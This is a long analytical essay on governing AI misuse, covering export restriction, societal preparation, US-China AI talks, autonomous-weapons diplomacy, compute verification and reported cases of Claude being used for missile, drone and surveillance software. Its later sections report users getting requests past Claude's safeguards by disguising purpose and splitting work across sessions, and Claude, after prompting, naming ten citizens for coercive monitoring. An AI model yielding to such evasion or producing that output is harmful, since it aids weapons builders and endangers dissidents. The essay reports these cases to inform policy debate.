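The argument fits software patches best, because a company that maintains a popular browser can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone who uses it. Anthropic tried to use this advantage in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026), the company withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public but gave early access to major technology, security and financial firms, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

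After a flaw is found, someone still has to check that it is real, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get people to install it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that if a cheap AI model produces many false leads, checking them may cost defenders more than the model saves them in searching.

Physical infrastructure takes too long to upgrade if work starts only after a frontier model shows a dangerous capability. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its staff cannot easily update or switch off, and a power company can take years to replace its control systems. New vaccine factories also take too long to build. Governments would have to start these projects well before the capability appears, either because they trust a forecast or because the projects are worth having anyway. Better recovery plans and stocks of protective equipment take less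 time, but whether they are ready when needed depends on whether somebody has already set aside the money.

This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. If they are right, schools and hospitals will also be slow to use AI to defend themselves, while a criminal can switch to a new tool overnight. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Faster adoption would help both hospitals and their attackers.

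Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can adopt AI without slow organisational change, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American federal government does badly, whereas a president can restrict companies by acting alone. They think learning to build resilience is still worthwhile, even though it is harder. If a country has relied on restriction and neglected its defences, a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could leave it exposed.

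### If attack stays cheaper than defence

Preparation works well when one fix protects everyone, but some targets need protecting one at a time. Suppose an attack on a town's water supply costs $10,000, protecting one town costs $1 million, and a country has 10,000 towns. The government would have to spend $10 billion to stop a $10,000 attack. Better AI might make both the attack and the protection cheaper and leave the country no safer.

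Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting cyber tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes, so they need a different argument against restriction where it has changed.

Supporters of preparing society and keeping AI open can reply that governments can shift the balance back towards defence. A country doesn't have to protect every target if it can watch the few suppliers of something attackers need, and a town that can restore its water within hours loses much less from an attack. Supporters would also say that a stronger desire to restrict AI doesn't make restrictions easier to enforce, and that if the tools will spread anyway, an expensive defence is better than none.

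This is a good reply for attacks whose damage people can repair, but a much weaker one for an attack that could kill millions before anyone can respond. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, that the necessary changes may be too hard, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. She still prefers adaptation to clamping down on access. But for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, her own argument supports fairly strict controls for as long as they work, because they give society more time to prepare.

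*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests how to decide when a withheld model can be released. It compares the risk from releasing the model with the harm society can absorb, so a release that is unacceptable today might become acceptable once defences are in place. *Beyond the Binary* likewise argues that preparation should reinforce controls on AI, not replace them. But a published model reaches every country at once, including those that have prepared least.

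### Countries left outside

Poorer countries would be among the least prepared, and restriction leaves them with the fewest alternatives. According to figures that Gomes collects, only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A government elsewhere can usually either run somebody else's open-weight model on its own servers or send its citizens' data to a foreign company. Lower prices for the foreign service don't make the government any less dependent on it.

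Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. If a group of rich countries withholds AI and offers nothing in return, the countries left out have good reason to call this unfair.

China makes a related objection, that exclusive groups of states deny outsiders a technology everyone should share. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, as Commey summarises it, calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and help for developing countries. China has an obvious interest in making this objection, since its companies publish many of the leading open models and American export controls target its access to chips. It also controls AI tightly at home, where public AI services must follow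 content rules and some must pass security assessments. None of this makes the objection wrong, and a Brazilian or Kenyan official could make it without sharing China's motives.

Still, publishing a model's weights gives poorer countries less than it seems to. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it. A health ministry without that hardware gains little from the download. Limits on only the largest and most dangerous models might therefore deprive poorer countries of fairly little, provided they could still get smaller ones. The limits would need constant revision, because if Toner is right about costs, a small model will soon be able to do what only the largest can do now.

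## The case for rules agreed between states

If every American company refused to help with cyberattacks, a criminal could still turn to a Chinese model, and the same would be true in reverse. Supporters of international rules conclude that no country can contain the risk alone. They add that even bitter rivals want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, so they might agree on this even if they agree on little else.

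### What rivals have in common

The American and Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays know each other from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Besides shared safety guidelines, Kyle Chan wants the two governments to exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. He also wants an emergency line between the governments. If a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's work, officials who could reach each other quickly would have a better chance of discovering the deception before anyone retaliated.

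Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, thinks this kind of cooperation is easier than ordinary arms control because each country would have to limit only what third parties can get, not its own AI.

Suppose two governments can each restrict their own companies' models, at a cost of 2 units in lost business and the expense of checks. If both do, each avoids 5 units of harm. If only one does, attackers switch to the other country's models and neither government avoids any harm. These figures are invented to illustrate the problem.

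| | China restricts | China does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| United States restricts | 3 for each | −2 for the US, 0 for China |
| United States does not restrict | 0 for the US, −2 for China | 0 for each |

Once both governments restrict their models, neither gains by stopping, since its payoff would drop from 3 to 0. But a government that restricts its models alone loses 2, so neither wants to go first. Each mainly needs confidence that the other will also restrict its models, which shared guidelines and regular exchanges of information might provide. Military AI is harder to limit by agreement. If a new weapon gives a government an advantage whether or not its rival builds one, both have a reason to break a promise not to build it, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

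Misuse often hurts one government more than the other, unlike in the example. Some governments tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners. If one government expected restriction to save it only 1 unit of harm, it would be better off doing nothing. The common interest is therefore strongest for biological attacks, because an epidemic can spread back to the country where it started, and weaker for hacking and fraud.

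Qi Haotian, whose essay supports Chan's proposals, would begin with small projects on specific dangers, such as limits on the information users can get from models about chemical and biological weapons. Through these projects, officials could build working trust without first agreeing on political values. He also warns that broad restrictions would hold back poorer countries, and wants the two powers to help those countries develop the means to police misuse.

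Zheng doubts that two countries are enough, because attackers would move to whichever country regulated least. In Zheng's account, the nuclear regime depended on three things: governments controlled scarce materials, they took responsibility for firms and individuals on their territory, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI spreads too easily for controlling materials to work as well, but the other two don't depend on scarcity. A government can hold a developer on its territory responsible for releasing a dangerous model even if nobody can recall the copies.

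Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, is more pessimistic. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for in nuclear arms control, and governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks controls will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement both can accept. He asks for more cooperation than controls require. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam.

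### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. Later that year, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject again in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," explaining that the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

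Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither measure restrains either country's AI or includes any way to enforce or verify it. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to make accidental escalation less likely. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was one such measure. It let the two leaders explain themselves in a crisis, though it removed no missiles.

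An AI channel could be useful in the same way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but both companies were American. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if similar agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that much depends on who is at each end of the line and what counts as an incident. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash would probably concern different officials.

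The channel does not appear to be working yet. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the two countries as establishing the channel. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

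Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent announced the most concrete result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

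VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding was missing from every written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The governments also have not defined a major operation or explained how anyone would check compliance. Even a firm promise to involve humans might mean little, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved but has only six seconds for each.

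Rivalry continued around the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chan himself told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, which suggests that the talks could suffer if the lead shrank.

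China would rather work through larger bodies. Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, while Washington rejected attempts to regulate AI in international bodies. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from Sputnik's Chinese service. So even if the two governments agree on the danger from terrorists, they disagree about who should write the rules.

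### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing one kind of military AI, lethal autonomous weapons. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person decides whether to fire.

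The laws of war already apply to these weapons. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. States disagree about whether to add specific bans and limits. They are discussing the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

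Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, opposition from Russia, the United States and others sent the subject back to a group of experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, went slightly further by giving the experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks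 to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), regretted a missed opportunity. Both had a point. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text, so two more years could produce a full draft. But the countries that refused binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

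No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These votes put pressure on the countries that object, but General Assembly resolutions on weapons do not bind them.

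The countries that want a ban could write their own treaty, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and adopt stricter rules without waiting for Moscow or Washington. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 five members on or near Russia's border (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might persuade many armies not to buy them, but members would probably face the same pressure to leave if they felt threatened by a neighbour outside it.

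Rules for armies might also affect armed groups and criminals. The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to both unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ban would leave fewer such weapons for them to buy, steal or capture. It would do much less to stop a group from fitting downloaded software to a commercial drone.

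### Military AI outside the weapons talks

Armed forces use AI mostly to sort intelligence, recommend targets, plan operations and manage supplies, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might cover almost none of these uses. Since 2023, governments have tried to cover military AI more broadly with voluntary principles, through a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain begun by the Netherlands and South Korea.

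The great powers have become less willing to endorse even these. The United States and China both supported the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the "blueprint for action" in Seoul the following year. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Signing would have committed them to little, so their refusal makes stronger agreements look less likely.

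The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A military system that is later used for ordinary policing does come under the Act. But a European army that buys targeting software does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and has to follow only the laws of war and its own country's rules.

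### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Without a treaty, a private contract can limit what an army does with AI. Anthropic had an agreement with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the department used Claude on classified networks. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of a supplier.

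Defence officials said that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose and that the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. They objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. This is a serious argument, because voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a commander should not have to wonder in the middle of an operation whether a supplier will object.

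Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that current models were too unreliable to control weapons with no human involved. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can legally buy scattered data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not rule out autonomous weapons forever, and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

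The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Amodei might be right about the dangers even if a company is the wrong body to set the limits, and the department could have ended the contract without punishing the supplier. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

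OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order, and said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. One company's refusal therefore limits a government only if the other suppliers insist on similar terms. A refusal has no effect on an army that uses an open-weight model or trains its own, and China's and Russia's armed forces can do both.

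### What inspectors could check

A binding treaty between states would need a way to catch cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Barnett and his colleagues published in November 2025, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep their chips at declared, monitored sites.

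The two limits are consistent with each other. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in a typical training run, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations. Inspectors could safely ignore a university group with a dozen chips. But a thousand hidden chips would reach that total in about a month, and manufacturers sell millions of AI chips, so losing track of even a fairly small fraction would matter.

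Chips are the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could compare the factories' records with what they count in data centres. Large clusters also use a lot of electricity and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. O'Hanlon's point about footprints therefore holds for a criminal running a small model, but much less for a company training a huge one. The largest gap would be the chips that companies sold before the treaty began, since nobody has a full list of them.

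Checking what a chip is doing takes more work. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show a training history that explains the saved records. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check whether that history was true.

If a share f of the chips takes part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine s chips at random, the chance that they examine at least one of those taking part is 1 − (1 − f)^s. With 1% of the chips taking part, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. The required sample does not grow with the total number of chips, which makes the method practical even for very large data centres. But the calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, so the method depends on a reliable register. Developers would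 also want proof that the inspectors could not steal their models.

Research would be hardest to verify. A better training method may start with a few people and a whiteboard, and inspectors could do little more than interview staff, read publications and protect whistleblowers. Yet a treaty that ignored research would soon weaken, because the costs Toner describes are falling. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the limit of 10^24 calculations would have to fall to 10^23 in a little over three years to stay equally strict.

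So a register of new chips looks like a realistic first step, with a ban on certain research still distant. Even a register would require China to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors and the United States to reveal where its most valuable computers are. Neither government has shown much interest.

### Governments that refuse or cheat

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the governments that cause the most worry are the least likely to obey it. Their best example is North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors began work in 1992, their samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, suspended the decision, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused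 North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The inspectors noticed the missing plutonium within months, but other governments then failed to agree on a response strong enough to change North Korea's mind. Sanctions made the country poorer without making it disarm, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. The treaty also made leaving easy. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so a government can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

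An AI treaty could make withdrawal less attractive by requiring members to return imported chips when they leave, or to buy only chips that the supplier can disable. But Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to chips with some of the necessary security features, and a government that is leaving a treaty may keep its chips anyway. Cheating would also be harder to detect than under a nuclear treaty, because plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can measure, while a copied file of model weights does not.

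Supporters' better answer is that a treaty doesn't need North Korea's signature. North Korea depends on chips, accounts and published models from other countries, so an agreement among those countries could restrict it without its consent. Zheng makes a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bound only governments but still made it harder for terrorists to get nuclear material.

That answer works only as long as the suppliers stay united and few. The number of signatures is also a poor measure of a treaty's success, since the few states that refuse to sign may pose most of the risk. A treaty would still be worth having if it stopped those states from buying what they need.

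An agreement among suppliers also does not restrain the suppliers' own armed forces. The United States, China and Russia might cooperate against terrorists while refusing every limit on their own weapons, and their diplomacy so far roughly fits this pattern. They do not yet have much to offer other countries that would match the promise of disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Where the three views part

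Supporters of denial, preparation and treaties all accept that some people would misuse powerful AI. They disagree largely because they expect different answers to three practical questions.

The value of strict controls depends on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. If a chatbot gives a would-be terrorist little more than a library does, strict controls burden millions of people with almost no benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to concentrate on ordinary defences. If it can replace years of training, controls that delay attackers even briefly may be very valuable. How much AI adds could easily differ between hacking, where attackers can try again within seconds, and biology, where they also need materials and practical skill.

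Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that controls can only delay access to advanced AI, so it matters whether the delay lasts three months or three years, and which defences a country could build in that time.

If smugglers can move chips easily and excluded users can rent computers abroad, one country's restrictions will mostly divert the trade. That strengthens the argument for a treaty but also makes the treaty harder to enforce. If governments cannot police AI across borders even when they cooperate, preparation is the only one of the three policies that a country can still carry out by itself.

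## Weapons, targeting and surveillance by states and armed groups

Most public evidence of how AI helps people build weapons comes from one company's investigations. In the most detailed case, a cell in northern Yemen used Anthropic's Claude models to work on missiles.

### The missile cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic found the cell running three programmes. One was a guided rocket that would home in on its target at the end of its flight, steered by a cheap computer of the kind found in phones. Another was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Sanaa to Tel Aviv. The third was a planned family of missiles called "R2000". One version would carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

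Such weapons need guidance, navigation and control software, which tracks a missile's position and keeps correcting its course, and few people can write it. The cell used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted existing open-source flight software to the rocket's computer, adjusted its settings and simulated flights. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?* reports that Claude helped simulate and model the ballistic missile, partly to reduce the need for physical tests.

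Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. The cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and by spreading the work over many sessions, none of which revealed the whole plan. It test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since the cell asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the cell, but the cell had already built simulation tools that work offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. David Reis, who works for an AI security company, told The National that platforms and investigators lose track of such work once somebody takes it offline. Bans can't disable those tools, but the tools only test designs. To keep writing guidance software at the same pace, the cell would need more engineers, new accounts or another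 model.

Anthropic doesn't say who the cell worked for, but several press reports name the Houthis, who control the area. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons, according to AP. His statement implies a denial, but it doesn't rule out that engineers in the area used Claude for part of the work.

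Trevor Ball, an analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis are far from able to build hypersonic missiles, regardless of what they ask Claude. They already have Iranian-made anti-ship missiles that can change course in flight, and Ball thought they probably wanted to depend less on shipments from Iran. In October 2026, missiles struck Riyadh's airport with a range and accuracy that reportedly surprised Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles* reported that nobody had established whether Claude played any part.

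### Drones, air defences and warships

The Russian freelancers who trained software on Ukrainian combat footage were designing a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They used Claude Code to write most of the swarm's software. A small language model on board would control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. Other software would locate enemy drone pilots.

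The team tested its work in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flight. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance programming, so a provider looking for military customers could easily have missed the ninth.

The Chinese researcher linked to the Academy of Military Sciences built a suite of about 16 programs for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. It estimated what each enemy radar could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming missions over several days. Partway through the work, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, missile batteries and major air bases.

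Anthropic does not claim that China's armed forces adopted this software. China has many programmers who could have written it, so Claude probably helped the researcher more by saving time than by supplying a missing skill. The same is true of another user in China, who had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and then criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer.

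For his handbooks on US naval forces, the Iran-linked user collected the names of American personnel from military photo captions, the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. He also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals and other equipment. Claude helped him build software that did much of the collecting automatically, though a patient team could have done all this by hand.

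### Surveillance systems

One person used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and it went into use, whereas the rocket apparently failed its test and the drone swarm probably never flew. The builder, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, relied on Claude for most of the engineering. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

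Officers can also ask Lakana 360 for an AI-written dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil-society groups. Lakana 360 runs on local computers with local AI models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not stop the platform from running.

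In Iran, two units that Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies built tools for a shared system of files on citizens. One belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other used Claude to make a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-time guide, that collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of the requests to build surveillance software.

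A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and produced a manual for its staff on how to make Claude play an intelligence analyst. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a related case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing dissent. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

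These governments spied on their citizens long before they had AI. But reading messages and compiling files takes many people, and the cost of employing them has protected anyone the police did not consider important. That protection weakens if AI lets one analyst do the work of a whole office.

### How much Claude added

Gulf News' *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* notes that the specifications and capabilities in these cases come from activity that Anthropic observed, and that nobody has independently verified them. Investigators of secret weapons programmes have traditionally worked partly from recovered hardware, which other experts can examine, but the main evidence here is a private company's customer records.

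Anthropic also has an interest in how the cases look, since they make its investigators seem vigilant and its product powerful. But it admits to failures it could have kept quiet about, including the requests its safeguards let through and the toolkit that survived its bans. The basic facts therefore seem credible, but Anthropic's judgement of how much Claude helped deserves more caution.

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from a research network on extremism and technology, says that no earlier public case shows an armed group using commercial AI in place of engineers on such a scale. It suggests that the Yemeni cell and the Russian freelancers may be part of a larger pattern. Two cases are weak evidence for that, especially since both come from Anthropic, which says it picked its most notable cases, not typical ones. GNET's phrase "replacing an engineering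 team" may also mislead. According to Anthropic, the weapon builders it caught already had the rocket or drone hardware and knew how to use it, and Claude wrote software for them.

Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. They might have hired a programmer, used the open-source flight software themselves or waited for Iranian parts. According to Gulf News, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models had become much better at this kind of work within a year. That makes a larger effect from AI more likely in future.

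Suppose a missile takes four years to develop, one for the software and three for engines, materials and flight tests. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes about 37 months instead of 48. A surveillance platform that is nearly all software might take a tenth of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why Claude could help Mali's intelligence service more than a rocket builder. The comparison holds only if the rocket builder could eventually have found software engineers without AI. If he could not, AI might let him build a guided missile that he otherwise could not have built at all.

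### Drone software in simulation

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which the company released on the same day as these cases, tested what models can do in such work without human help. In the main weapons test, a model had to write software that would steer a small simulated drone into a vehicle. Each launch started the drone about 100 metres up and 300 to 450 metres from the vehicle, which the test marked only in the first camera image. The drone had no satellite navigation and 90 seconds to hit its target.

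Each model had 12 launches per trial. After each launch, it received the result, the flight path, sensor records and camera images, and it could change its code before the next. The researchers ran five trials in each of nine settings, which varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings, for a total of 540 launches per model. Every launch counted towards the score, including early attempts, so the score reflects how quickly a model gets its software working as well as how good the final version is.

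In another test, the drone had to drop small payloads on a target, and a flight succeeded if they typically landed less than five metres away from it. The table compares Claude Opus 5, the best performer overall, with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model.

| Task | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, high-visibility car | 80% | 15% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings together | 20% | 1.6% |
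| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a still target | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | Almost none |

Nearly half of Opus 5's hits and almost all of Kimi K3's were on the parked car. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and the other models never did. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, and an enemy who knows that drones are around will use all three defences.

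The models also performed poorly when the researchers interfered with satellite navigation, as both sides do in Ukraine. When the signal only dropped out, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres from its destination, and about a third of its flights came within five metres. Kimi K3 kept relying on the bad signal and finished more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded against the most aggressive false signals.

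The simulation leaves out much of what makes a weapon hard to build. Its images are far simpler than a real camera's, and the models never have to deal with badly made parts, find explosives or set up a workshop. Anthropic still treats the scores as a lower bound, because the models had no internet access, no finished code to reuse and no human partner to correct their mistakes. Real drones may also have better cameras or a ready-made component that tracks the target.

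This argument is only partly convincing. A competent partner would surely correct some of the mistakes, but software that works in a simulator can still fail on real hardware. The cell in Yemen also simulated flights, and its rocket apparently failed. The ready-made components also count partly against the argument, because an armed group that can buy target-tracking equipment has less need of an AI model to write the software.

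### Finding people from what they post

Military and intelligence services also need to find their targets, and Kimi K3 came much closer to the best models at this task. In one test, models with a search tool had to guess where people lived from a week of their old Twitter posts. Across 1,697 users, the median error was 20.1 kilometres for Claude Mythos Preview and 26.4 for Kimi K3. Always guessing New York gave an error of 727 kilometres.

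An error of 20 kilometres is small enough to identify a user's city but too large to identify their house. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one of six models guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Most of these users had named a street, a campus building or another revealing place, and the researchers attributed 23 of the 135 results mainly to luck. They also limited the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, so someone unconcerned with privacy might locate people more accurately.

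When estimating where a photograph was taken from the image alone, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres and Opus 5 had a median error of 181 kilometres. Champion players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres, though they worked with different pictures. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, but it placed nearly 17% of the photographs within one kilometre of the correct location, almost as many as Opus 5.

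The models also had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person in invented protest movements set in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in 11 minutes. Other AI models wrote the posts, which the researchers concede were not fully realistic. The researchers ran no trial with human analysts, so the time saved is much clearer than any gain in accuracy.

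By restricting access to the best closed models, governments can still keep some ability to write drone software away from people who would misuse it. This does less to protect dissidents from being located, because a model that anyone can download can already locate people nearly as well.

### North Korea's older chips

North Korea has far more money and engineers than the cell in Yemen, but much less is publicly known about how it uses AI. In a newspaper column, *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the political scientist Kim Sang-bae argues that the country cannot develop frontier models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. It reportedly uses older server processors, consumer graphics cards and phone chips instead to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned vehicles.

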